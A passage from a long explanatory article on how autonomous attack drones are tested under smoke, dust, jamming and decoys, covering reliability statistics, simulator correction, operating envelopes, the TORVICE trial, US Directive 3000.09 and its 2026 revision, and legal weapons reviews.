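The table shows the same drone with other mixes of conditions.

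| Clear air | Dust | Jamming | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 94.6% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 78.5% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 60.8% |

A drone required to succeed in 75 per cent of its trials would pass with the first two mixes, even though it fails in most attacks under jamming.

Testers can inflate the rate without meaning to. If they plan 100 flights with the middle mix, but bad weather and radio restrictions cancel half the flights in dust and under jamming, the rate over the remaining 75 flights rises to about 85 per cent.

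The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research body that works for the Pentagon, defines reliability as the ability to perform a function "under given operating and environmental conditions", so each rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. A commander who has a separate rate for each condition can work out the average for a particular mission. But an opponent who can jam every attack will keep this drone's rate at 40 per cent. None of the three rates covers dust and jamming together.

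### What a run without failures shows

If a drone fails in a share *p* of its attacks, and each result is independent of the others, the chance of *n* attacks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on *p* with 95 per cent confidence, testers set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 attacks, *p* is about 0.01. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent or higher, 300 attacks without a failure would occur no more than about 5 per cent of the time. The limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of attacks.

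A trial without failures doesn't show how far below the limit the true failure rate lies. A drone that fails once in 200 attacks would complete 300 without a failure 22 per cent of the time. The 2016 presentation *Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E* notes that when there are zero failures, classical methods can only supply a limit, not an estimate. A single failure in the 300 attacks raises that limit to about 1.6 per cent, and testers would then need 473 attacks in all, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

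The limit on the failure rate applies only to conditions like those in the trials, so three hundred flights in clear air put no limit on the rate in smoke.

The flights must also be independent, which is hard to achieve outdoors. Suppose testers make 30 flights a day for ten days. Flights on the same day share the wind, the light and often the smoke generator. A common correction divides the number of flights by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of flights per day and *r* is the correlation between results on the same day. If *r* is 0.2, the 300 flights provide about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to about 7 per cent.

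Failures may also cluster after the weapon enters service. IDA warns that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly all at once. An average failure rate of 1 per cent could mean that one drone in a hundred fails on a typical day, or that a whole swarm fails on one day in a hundred.

### Forty-five flights in each condition

To show with 90 per cent confidence that a weapon succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time, testers need at least 45 trials without a failure, because 0.95ⁿ first falls below 0.10 at n = 45. The same evidence for each of six conditions requires 270 trials, which would take 68 days at four flights a day.

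Good weapons often fail this test. A weapon that succeeds 99 per cent of the time in each of the six conditions has only a 7 per cent chance of completing all 270 flights without a failure. Testers can allow one failure in each condition if they raise the number of flights per condition from 45 to 77, for a total of 462. The same weapon then has about a 30 per cent chance of passing in all six.

A lower standard requires far fewer flights. Showing 80 per cent success with 80 per cent confidence takes only eight flights without a failure. That standard might be enough for a cheap drone that attacks isolated radar sites, where a failure usually means a miss, but not for one that might attack a tractor by mistake. Testers should therefore count missed targets and wrong attacks separately and set a stricter limit for wrong attacks.

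### Correcting the simulator with matched runs

Few weapons programmes can afford hundreds of live flights in every condition, but simulated flights are cheap. Testers can combine the two by recreating each live flight in the simulator, with the same route, target, light and smoke as far as they can measure them. These matched runs show how far the simulator is off, and testers can apply the difference to a much larger set of simulated flights:

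corrected rate = S + (L − M)

S is the success rate over the large set, L is the live success rate, and M is the simulated success rate in the matched runs.

Suppose a drone succeeds in 60 of 100 live attacks in smoke and in 68 of 100 simulated attacks matched to them. The simulator overstates the success rate by 8 percentage points. In 10,000 simulated attacks covering the full range of smoke, the drone succeeds 64 per cent of the time, so the corrected rate is 64 − 8, or 56 per cent. This is lower than the live rate of 60 per cent because the live attacks happened to be in slightly easier smoke than average, as indicated by the simulated rate of 68 per cent in matched conditions and 64 per cent across the full range.

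The correction works well only if live and simulated attacks tend to succeed and fail together. Let ρ be the correlation between the result of a live attack and the result of its matched run. When ρ is low, the simulator's results deserve less weight, so statisticians use a more general formula:

corrected rate = L + *w*(S − M)

A weight *w* of 1 gives the same answer as before, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. With so many simulated runs that S has almost no random error, the variance of the corrected rate is

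(σ_L² + *w*²σ_M² − 2*w*ρσ_Lσ_M) / *n*

where σ_L and σ_M are the standard deviations of the live and matched results and *n* is the number of pairs. The variance is smallest when *w* = ρσ_L/σ_M, and it then equals

(1 − ρ²) × σ_L²/*n*

Since σ_L²/*n* is the variance from live flights alone, the simulator reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² of its former value.

| ρ | Variance left | 100 live flights are worth |
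|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 278 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 526 |

With a ρ of 0.8, the best weight in the example is about 0.84, and the corrected rate is 57 per cent. The margin of error shrinks from about ±10 percentage points to about ±6. With a ρ of 0.3, the simulator adds almost no precision, and applying the full correction, with a weight of 1, would make the estimate less precise than one based on the live flights alone.

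This ρ is different from the correlation of 0.84 in the study of indoor robots, which compared the average scores of nine programs. A simulator can rank programs correctly and still be poor at predicting which individual attacks will fail.

### Why the correlation may collapse in smoke

Two simulators with the same average error can have very different values of ρ. The table shows two possible sets of 100 matched runs, each with 60 live successes and 68 simulated ones.

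| Result | ρ about 0.8 | ρ about 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 59 | 48 |
| Only the simulated attack succeeds | 9 | 20 |
| Only the live attack succeeds | 1 | 12 |
| Both fail | 31 | 20 |

The left-hand column is plausible for clear air. An attack's success there depends mainly on distance, viewing angle and trees in the way, which a simulator can reproduce. In smoke, it also depends on whether a gap opens in the last few seconds. Simulated smoke may have the right density and number of gaps, but the gaps will open at different moments than in the live trial, so the results may look more like the right-hand column.

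Testers who assumed that the clear-air value still held in smoke would count 100 live flights as worth 278, when they were worth about 110. The size of the correction may also differ between conditions, so testers need matched runs in each condition to estimate both figures.

Measuring ρ in smoke also requires a good record of the smoke. In the Army's trial of vehicle detectors, lasers measured the smoke along only two paths, which would not be enough to recreate what the camera saw. Small samples add uncertainty. If 20 matched runs give a ρ of 0.8, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.55 and 0.92, so the simulator might remove anywhere from 31 to 84 per cent of the variance.

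A simulated system can fail to match the real one at the sensor even when both run the same software. *A Monte Carlo Approach to Closing the Reality Gap* (2020) describes mission software for a small unarmed ground vehicle that was developed in simulation and then run on a modified remote-controlled truck at the US Military Academy at West Point. The software was the same except that the real truck received its GPS position and pitch through a separate circuit board. A weapon with a similar difference might respond to jamming differently from its simulated copy.

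### Giving simulated results a weight

Testers may also have results from the manufacturer or from earlier versions of the weapon, with no matched runs to compare. *Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E* notes that no classical statistical method for combining data from different sources is universally accepted. In *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Continuously Evolving Systems*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) describe research for the Pentagon's test office that used Bayesian methods, which start from earlier evidence and update it with new results. They list contractor, developmental, live-fire, simulated and operational results as possible inputs.

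One Bayesian method counts each earlier result as a fraction of a live trial. Suppose a drone succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulated attacks but only 12 of 20 live ones. The following estimates use no other prior information.

| Weight of one simulated attack | Combined success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 0.02 | 75% |
| 1 | 89% |

At full weight, the simulated attacks far outweigh the live ones, but at a weight of 0.02 they count as 20 live trials. Testers cannot tell from the simulated results which weight is right, so they have to justify their choice by comparing the simulator with live data. They should also report how the answer changes with other weights, because an official who sees only the 75 per cent figure would not know that it depends on a judgement about the simulator.

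### Choosing what to fly

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) collects non-binding advice for government testers. It estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and friendly forces could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. Its claim that simulation can address "all operational conditions and edge cases" is too optimistic, and elsewhere the guidebook warns against relying too much on simulated results.

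Testers can choose test conditions by working backwards from an outcome they want to prevent. If that outcome is an attack on a tractor, they ask which faulty decisions could cause it and what could lead to each one, such as dust that hides the tractor's outline while a jammer blocks the operator's picture. A team used a formal version of this method, system-theoretic process analysis, on an uncrewed aircraft that was flown by a neural network and had already been through the mandatory safety reviews. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures.

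A statistical design called an orthogonal array can then cut the number of flights. For the 1,200 combinations of smoke, jamming, background, sun angle and decoy in the earlier example, it covers every pair of settings in 25 flights, so each of the five smoke densities is tested with each of the five jamming levels at least once. Testers could fly these in about a week. They would catch a drone that always fails when smoke and jamming coincide. But with only one flight for each pairing of smoke and jamming levels, they would have a 70 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs 30 per cent of the time, and they might miss failures that need three particular settings at once.

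The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has trained its staff to judge test plans by breadth of coverage, confidence level and power, which is the chance that a trial will detect a difference that really exists. If a drone succeeds 90 per cent of the time in clear air and 70 per cent in dust, 20 flights in each condition have only about a one in three chance of showing a statistically significant difference. It takes about 62 flights in each to raise that chance to 80 per cent. A report that dust had "no significant effect" may therefore mean only that the trial was too small.

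Good test design can save a lot of equipment. STAT COE's *Scientific Test & Analysis Techniques* quotes James Geurts, then the US Navy's head of acquisition, as saying that one ship programme avoided $16 million in test costs and saved more than 72 missiles. STAT COE, the Pentagon centre that advises programmes on test design, uses the quotation to promote its work.

### Finding where performance breaks

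If a drone passes in light smoke and fails in thick smoke, its limit is somewhere in between. Testers can find it by thickening the smoke in small steps. Flights at densities where the drone almost always succeeds or almost always fails reveal little about the limit, so testers should run most flights at densities where the success rate changes fastest.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends searching for such regions in simulation and then testing them live. This saves flights if the simulated limit is roughly right. If the simulated smoke is too thin, the real limit will lie in conditions the simulator rated safe, so testers also need live flights well inside the simulated limit. The test conditions should be most closely spaced at the mild end, because the detector in the artificial fog test lost more than a third of its total score at the lightest fog level.

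Some hazards, such as decoys, have no natural steps from mild to severe, and an opponent may find a weakness that no step covers. Testers therefore also need people who act as the opponent and try to make the weapon fail by any means within agreed limits. The 300-trial calculation does not apply to these attempts, because it assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions, whereas hostile testers look for the worst ones. If they fool the drone in 8 of 10 attempts, that does not mean it will fail 80 per cent of the time in service. The useful facts are which trick worked, what it required, and how much the testers knew about the drone, because a trick that needs a tin of paint and an afternoon is a greater danger than one that needs a copy of the software and a month.

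If testers acting as the enemy find no way to trick the system, that is weaker evidence than a successful trick, because the result depends on their skill and how much time they had. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, their assumptions about the enemy may also not match real threats.

### Conditions the developer has not seen

A developer who knows the test conditions can tune the software to them, even unintentionally. The Department of Defense guidebook tells testers to keep test data separate from training data and to update the test data as conditions and threats change. It also favours simulators that the government owns and runs independently of the developer.

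Testers can learn more about whether the software copes with something new by hiding a whole kind of smoke, background or decoy from the developer than by hiding individual flights that resemble ones the developer has seen. If all the smoke comes from one kind of generator and testers hide every fifth flight, software that has learned the look of that smoke will do well on the hidden flights too. A hidden condition can serve this purpose only once. If the developer learns that the drone failed in white smoke over snow and fixes the fault, a later success in the same conditions shows that the repair worked, but not how the drone handles something new.

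Any change to the software also raises doubts about earlier results. A programme that needs 68 days for its 270 flights cannot repeat them between monthly updates. Testers can instead run the old and new versions through the same 10,000 simulated attacks. If the versions make different decisions in 100 of them, those 100 are good candidates for live flights, along with attacks near the old limits and any that exposed earlier faults. This comparison will not reveal a change that appears only in real smoke, so testers still need some live flights in each important condition.

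Under the Department of Defense guidebook, testing continues after a weapon enters service, because testers often cannot complete it beforehand and many serious failures are very rare. The guidebook suggests plotting failures and wrong decisions over time to see whether the weapon is improving, but notes that most models for such curves do not account for changes in the environment. The failure rate might fall because the software improved or because the weather was clear for a month. It can also rise because opponents adapt, even if an update has no faults.

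### Drawing an operating envelope

Testers can use the results for each condition to propose an operating envelope. The table gives invented results for 45 live attacks at each of four smoke densities, without jamming. The transmission figures are for the drone's thermal camera. The last column gives the lowest success rate that the testers can claim with 90 per cent confidence.

| Transmission | Successful attacks | Lower limit on success rate |
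|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45 of 45 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 44 of 45 | 92% |
| 0.4 | 38 of 45 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 20 of 45 | 34% |

If the weapon has to succeed 90 per cent of the time, its envelope extends down to a transmission of 0.6. It cannot include 0.5, because nobody tested the drone between 0.6 and 0.4. Including 0.7 assumes that performance falls steadily as smoke thickens. That assumption is reasonable for smoke density but riskier for sun angle, where glare may cause trouble only in a narrow range.

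A drone that can handle smoke and jamming separately may fail when it faces both, so testers also have to fly it in both at once. The smoke limit may need to be stricter under jamming.

An envelope can also depend on the task. The Department of Defense guidebook proposes certifying autonomous systems for limited tasks first and adding others as evidence accumulates, much as people earn qualifications during training. A drone might qualify to follow a road in smoke before it qualifies to select a lorry as a target in the same conditions.

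### Whether troops can tell when they have left it

A limit of 0.6 in thermal transmission is useful to an engineer, but a soldier about to launch a drone cannot measure transmission through smoke that may be 20 kilometres away. A limit in words, such as "light smoke", would leave each soldier to judge what counts as light. Even a correct judgement at launch may no longer hold twenty minutes later, when the drone reaches the target.

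The drone can try to measure the conditions itself, but it then needs a safety margin. If its estimate of transmission is usually within 0.2 of the true value, it has to stop attacking when the estimate falls below 0.8 to be fairly sure that the true value is at least 0.6. Troops can therefore use only part of the envelope that the testers measured.

The Department of Defense guidebook describes runtime assurance, a way to enforce such limits. A separate layer of predictable software monitors the autonomous system and intervenes when it detects an anomaly. For example, it might block an attack when image contrast is too low. Testers need to check this layer both inside and outside the envelope. To show with 90 per cent confidence that it detects at least 95 per cent of departures, they would need another 45 trials without a miss for each kind of departure.

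Some departures from the envelope produce no warning. A drone has no instrument that detects a new decoy or paint scheme, and careful spoofing leaves its reported position looking normal. For these hazards, the envelope can only list which countermeasures testers tried and when. Troops would have to rely on recent intelligence about what the opponent is using, which may arrive only after attacks have gone wrong.

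### What the ranges cannot stage

Even a well-designed programme may lack the equipment for its most important flights. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's fiscal 2024 annual report, said that no US test range had enough transmitters, or enough variety, to imitate the radar, GPS and data-link jammers of a major military power. This shortage could hide weaknesses. For example, an opponent with five jammers might overwhelm an array of four antennas, but a test range with only two could not.

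Testers also had trouble arranging frequent GPS jamming and spoofing on several ranges at once, sometimes because of civil aviation rules. Airliners also use GPS, so an unrestricted test could disrupt their navigation. A programme may therefore get only a few short periods of jamming at fixed times and places, too few to cover the jamming conditions in its test plan.

The ranges also lacked enough mobile equipment to record the many radio signals present during a test. According to DOT&E, this often prevented testers from learning why a system performed poorly or from validating digital models of it. The shortage would also hinder matched runs, because testers cannot recreate jamming in a simulator without knowing what signal reached the weapon.

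Safety rules can keep live trials from covering the last moments of an attack. Range restrictions prevent target missiles from flying at or close to crewed ships, so the US Navy tests close defence on an unmanned former destroyer. In most torpedo tests, the weapon passes above or below the submarine. These are ordinary weapons, but trials in which an autonomous drone had to break off its dive would leave a similar gap, at the point where the link to its operator is most likely to fail.

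The fiscal 2025 edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* still asked for more jammers, more realistic radio traffic, and accurate copies of enemy vehicles with their usual camouflage and decoys. It also asked for a credible simulated range for testing the hardware and software of autonomous systems. Limits on live tests make simulation more attractive, but they also restrict the data available to check the simulator's accuracy. The office acknowledged that potential enemies were developing weapons faster than the Pentagon could produce validated, detailed models. Neither edition of the chapter mentions smoke or dust. The ranges may already have what they need for such tests, or few programmes may have asked for them.

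### The TORVICE trial

TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment) is the best-documented public trial of autonomous machines under deliberate attack. Australia, Britain and the United States ran it under AUKUS, their defence partnership. It took place at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia from 4 September to 5 October 2023 (Savage, 2024). Britain supplied two Viking robotic ground vehicles, and the United States brought a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with an autonomy system developed by the US Army.

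The vehicles carried no weapons but stood in for mobile launchers and other uncrewed ground vehicles on missions that included long-range strikes (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare and lasers and interfered with their navigation and timing. Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, says in its announcement *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* that the vehicles carried out many missions under these attacks, such as scouting a route.

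The people attacking the vehicles came from a different country than the suppliers, so they had less reason to go easy on the software than a developer testing its own product. The aim was also to find weaknesses as well as demonstrate success.

The U.S. Army's *Using long-distance control, Army tests robotic vehicle along challenging Australian terrain* describes a demonstration at Woomera and plans for a second phase from autumn 2017. Paul Rogers, who then headed the Army's vehicle research centre, said that soldiers would trust robotic vehicles only if they kept working on contact with the enemy. He expected this to require better antennas and software that detects problems and adjusts the mission.

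The official announcements from 2024 don't include results that show how resilient the vehicles were. The Australian government described the trial as a successful demonstration, which could mean that the vehicles completed their missions or that the scientists collected useful data on why they did not. To judge the vehicles' resilience, an outsider would need to know how many missions they completed with and without each kind of attack, how strong the attacks were, and whether the vehicles ever faced jamming and lasers together. Even those figures would apply mainly to the five vehicles in the trial. A diving drone that loses track of its position has a few seconds to find another way to steer and can't stop as a modified pickup truck can.

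## Who approves an autonomous weapon, and on what evidence

Officials must decide whether an autonomous weapon is fit for war, a decision the TORVICE trial did not require because its vehicles were unarmed. The United States has published fairly detailed rules for making that decision in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy that also supplies the usual definition of these weapons.

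The current version of the directive dates from January 2023. Michael Horowitz, whose office was responsible for it, called it "not a major policy change" and said it banned no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to serious ethical, legal and security risks. These descriptions are compatible because the directive sets out a procedure, and the protection it offers depends on the evidence officials demand as they follow it.

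### Two approvals, with tests in between

The Pentagon's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development (which begins roughly when the preliminary design is complete) and again before fielding. The head of research must also approve them before development, and the head of acquisition before fielding.

At the first review, the officials check that there are plans for testing. At the second, they check that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an opponent might do. The Department of Defense wants "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against adversaries who adapt and take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a trial in clear air without a jammer would not be enough.

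The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. If a jammer has cut the link, it can only break off. But the rule works only if the software can detect that the weapon has reached a limit. A drone with a spoofed position could attack a tractor outside the permitted area and still log the attack as inside it. To check this rule properly, testers have to falsify the drone's position near the boundary. The directive doesn't specify how poor the sensor data must be before a weapon has to stop.

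The Pentagon's policy defines failure broadly. The listed causes include jamming, spoofing and decoys, so a drone that attacks a plywood decoy howitzer has failed even if every component worked. The policy asks for an "acceptable" level of unintended attacks from a weapon that still does its job, rather than the lowest possible risk, which a weapon that never fired would achieve. It gives no figure to help designers choose between a bold and a cautious setting.

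After approval, the programme still needs a system for noticing changes that could lead to failures, whether in the environment, the data or the way troops use the weapon. Engineers have to check that each software change has not weakened critical safety features, and use simulation and other automated tools for this where feasible. They also have to show that they can reprogram the software quickly with new data. Quick reprogramming is useful when, for example, an opponent repaints its lorries, but each fix creates another version to test.

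A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those already approved. The directive does not define "substantially", but new software that lets a drone approved for deserts operate in forests would probably qualify. If an opponent starts using smoke against an unmodified drone, this rule does not trigger a new review, so the monitoring system has to detect the change.

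### Weapons that skip the senior review

Three kinds of system do not need the senior review: purely semi-autonomous weapons; supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles; and systems that act on equipment without lethal or physical force. All three still need realistic tests and a legal review.

These exemptions depend on the operator's role and the intended target, and only a little on how well a weapon works with bad data. A drone with target lock is exempt because a person marks the target, yet smoke can make its tracker jump to the wrong lorry, as it could in an autonomous drone. A supervised air-defence system like Patriot would probably be exempt when it defends a base against missiles, despite Patriot's errors in 2003.

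Just Security points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because of how troops use them. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still approved each attack. Under the directive, commanders need specific approval before using such a weapon autonomously. The pressure to use it that way would be greatest when jamming has cut the link to the operator, and the evidence on how it performs autonomously might be thin because no senior official had ever asked for it.

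In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not mention the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, so both should still apply. But under a waiver, no senior Pentagon official would have to check whether the tests included smoke.

Some critics would sort weapons differently. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, spoke at a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026. He urged policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Similarly, *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends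 extra oversight for systems with characteristics that make them unusually hard to test and maintain, without first settling a definition of autonomy.

Basing the level of scrutiny on how well a system is understood suits degraded sensing better than basing it on how autonomous the system is. A target-lock drone that relies on a neural network would get close attention, while an old, well-understood missile seeker might need less, even if the seeker is more autonomous.

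### How much smoke is realistic

The directive does not mention smoke, dust or weather by name. It gives no numbers itself, but has the Pentagon's research office oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and DOT&E, the operational test office, oversee standards for realistic operational tests.

Two programmes could therefore run very different trials and both claim to comply. One might fly 20 missions through thin smoke past a single jammer, and the other 20 missions through dense smoke with five jammers and a field of decoys. The second trial would provide more useful evidence, although its success rate would probably be lower.

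There is a case for leaving the wording open. A smoke density that suits a drone for dry valleys would be pointless for one that targets boats, and if a figure were published, developers would know what to tune for and opponents would know how much smoke to use. According to Just Security, American officials made a similar argument about other vague wording in the directive in 2016, when they told the United Nations that "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

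But the Pentagon could keep this flexibility and still require each programme to list, before the trials, the smoke, jamming and decoys it expects the weapon to meet, with reasons. After the trials, the programme would report a success rate for each. This would give reviewers specific claims to dispute, and the list could stay classified.

CNAS recommends giving testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, which might include shared models of the environment and enemy threats. This would stop each manufacturer from choosing simulated smoke that suits its own weapon. But a mistake in the shared smoke model could affect every weapon tested with it, so the common tools would need more checks against live tests than a single company's simulator does.

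### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The memorandum also called for a classified annex. On 16 September, Military Times still cited the 2023 directive as the rule. As of December 2026, no revised text is publicly known, so outsiders can judge a weapons programme only against the 2023 version, although the Pentagon may have changed its rules without publishing them.

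The memorandum defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the Pentagon adopts the second definition for weapons, testers would have to fly a drone in thicker smoke than its makers claim it can handle. The memorandum does not distinguish between a weapon that reliably breaks off outside its intended operating conditions and one that keeps attacking with a slightly lower success rate, although the first is safer.

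The White House also asked defence and intelligence officials to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, and asked for plans for an AI test range. But it told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so a revised directive could require more testing, less testing, or the same testing done faster.

### Fewer testers and a new command

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. The armed services run most operational tests, while DOT&E approves the test plans for major programmes and judges the results. Testing continued after the cuts, but DOT&E had fewer people to notice flaws such as a simulator that engineers had checked only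 in clear air.

The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Senate committee's draft defence act for 2027, meanwhile, would task the office with ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive opponents.

Monitoring after deployment also looks weak. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon division that helps teach staff its guidelines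 for responsible AI had filled only three of ten authorised posts. The survey suggests that the monitoring the directive relies on may not exist when a weapon is ready, but it does not show that anyone broke the directive, because some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

Project Agincourt, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, is meant to produce an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Its leaders want competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems get more money. They wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk. That is a fair criticism of certificates that rest on simulation alone, but it leaves open what evidence a weapon needs before its first use in combat.

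The directive partly answers this by defining fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". A weapon that attacks real enemies is hard to describe as only an experiment, so on a strict reading, final approval must come before combat, though not before competitions and exercises. The Pentagon could then use combat performance to decide how many drones to buy, but it would have to decide beforehand whether they were fit to use.

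Congress may change who tests autonomous weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft bill would let the Pentagon create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. If it does, the command's head would become the main operational test authority for such systems, according to an unofficial summary of the bill by PolicyRisk. The command's testers would know how troops use the weapons and could arrange trials quickly. But they would answer to an officer whose job is to spread autonomous weapons through the armed forces. That would make an outside check by DOT&E more valuable at a time when that office is shrinking.

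The same draft would make the directive's senior review a legal requirement. According to the Arms Control Association, it would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and an update of the policy on autonomous systems.

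These are committee drafts, and the final act may change or drop them. On 30 November, Project Agincourt's leaders were still preparing in case Congress did not legislate for the new command. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the defense secretary could then delegate powers he already has. The leaders' timetable set deadlines of the end of December for talks with Congress and 7 January for choosing a commander.

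### What the lawyers have to decide

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets many of the rules for protecting civilians in war. Its Article 36 requires each party to determine whether the use of a new weapon would "in some or all circumstances" break international law. Britain is a party and the United States is not, but the US Department of Defense requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding.

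The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target is unlawful everywhere. A drone that recognises lorries well in clear air but badly in dust is not banned by this rule, though using it in dust near civilians might still be unlawful. Its reviewers therefore need to know its error rate in each condition and where commanders mean to use it.

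The place matters because dust can change what the drone accepts as a target. Suppose it accepts 95 per cent of military lorries and 1 per cent of civilian ones in clear air, but 70 per cent of military lorries and 10 per cent of civilian ones in dust.

| Lorries on the road | Air | Military lorries attacked | Civilian lorries attacked | Civilian share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 military, 80 civilian | Clear | 19 | 0.8 | 4% |
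| 20 military, 80 civilian | Dust | 14 | 8 | 36% |
| 98 military, 2 civilian | Dust | 69 | 0.2 | 0.3% |

In the last two rows, the drone is equally bad at telling military lorries from civilian ones on both roads, but it hardly ever meets a civilian lorry on the second. The treaty sets no percentage above which an attack becomes unlawful. A lawyer could reasonably approve the drone for the second road in dust and refuse it for the first, even though a test range would produce the same error rates for both.

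The treaty's rules on precautions also require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. If they are in doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, they must presume that it still does. A pilot can turn away if the dust clears and the target turns out to be a tractor. Designers of an autonomous weapon have to provide for doubt in advance, with a monitor that detects poor sensor data and a fallback that stops the attack. If the software assigns too much confidence to its identifications in dust, the weapon will carry on when a careful person would hesitate. Measurements of the software's calibration in bad conditions are therefore legal evidence as well as engineering data.

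Article 36 does not specify how to test a weapon or require states to publish their reviews, and only a minority of states are known to carry out reviews regularly. Outsiders usually cannot find out whether the reviewing lawyers saw any results from tests in smoke or under jamming.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI and requires teams to manage the risks of AI throughout a system's life. The ministry wants its AI to be demonstrably reliable and robust, and says it will not accept weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American directive, JSP 936 lets the people who plan each trial decide how much smoke or jamming to include.

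United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In 2019 they adopted guiding principles, one of which calls for risk assessment during design, testing and deployment. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but disagreement over definitions was one of the main obstacles, according to Just Security. An expert group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. A new protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it, so even if the conference adopted one that required weapons testing, it could not have been in force by December 2026.

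### Does delay cost more lives than it saves?

Hegseth argued for speed when he announced the new command: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Troops keep fighting with a worse weapon while a better one is awaiting tests. Delay can also harm civilians if the old weapon is less accurate.

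The record of degraded sensing gives this argument considerable support. The Excalibur shell's hit rate collapsed within months, so a two-year test programme might have certified it against jamming that Russia had already improved on. Combat exposes a weapon to a real opponent's smoke and decoys, and to jammers that American test ranges lack.

Critics reply that it also harms real people. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials in September 2026 that the Pentagon had put AI adoption ahead of governance, and that faulty operations may have resulted. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets, but he is also concerned about failures. He said that people must first have confidence that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered",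 according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

A rough calculation illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose a new drone would save ten soldiers' lives a month, so delaying it for a six-month trial would lose 60 lives. The drone may also have a hidden fault that would kill 150 people before anyone discovered it in use, but that the trial would certainly find. The trial saves lives on balance only if the chance of such a fault is above 60/150, or 40 per cent. If testers could be certain of finding the same fault in one month, that threshold would drop to about 7 per cent.

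The calculation is too simple for a real decision, partly because the law does not let commanders trade civilian lives against soldiers' lives in this way. But it shows that the length of a trial matters as much as whether one takes place. A month of flights in combined smoke and jamming may be more useful than six months on a clear range.

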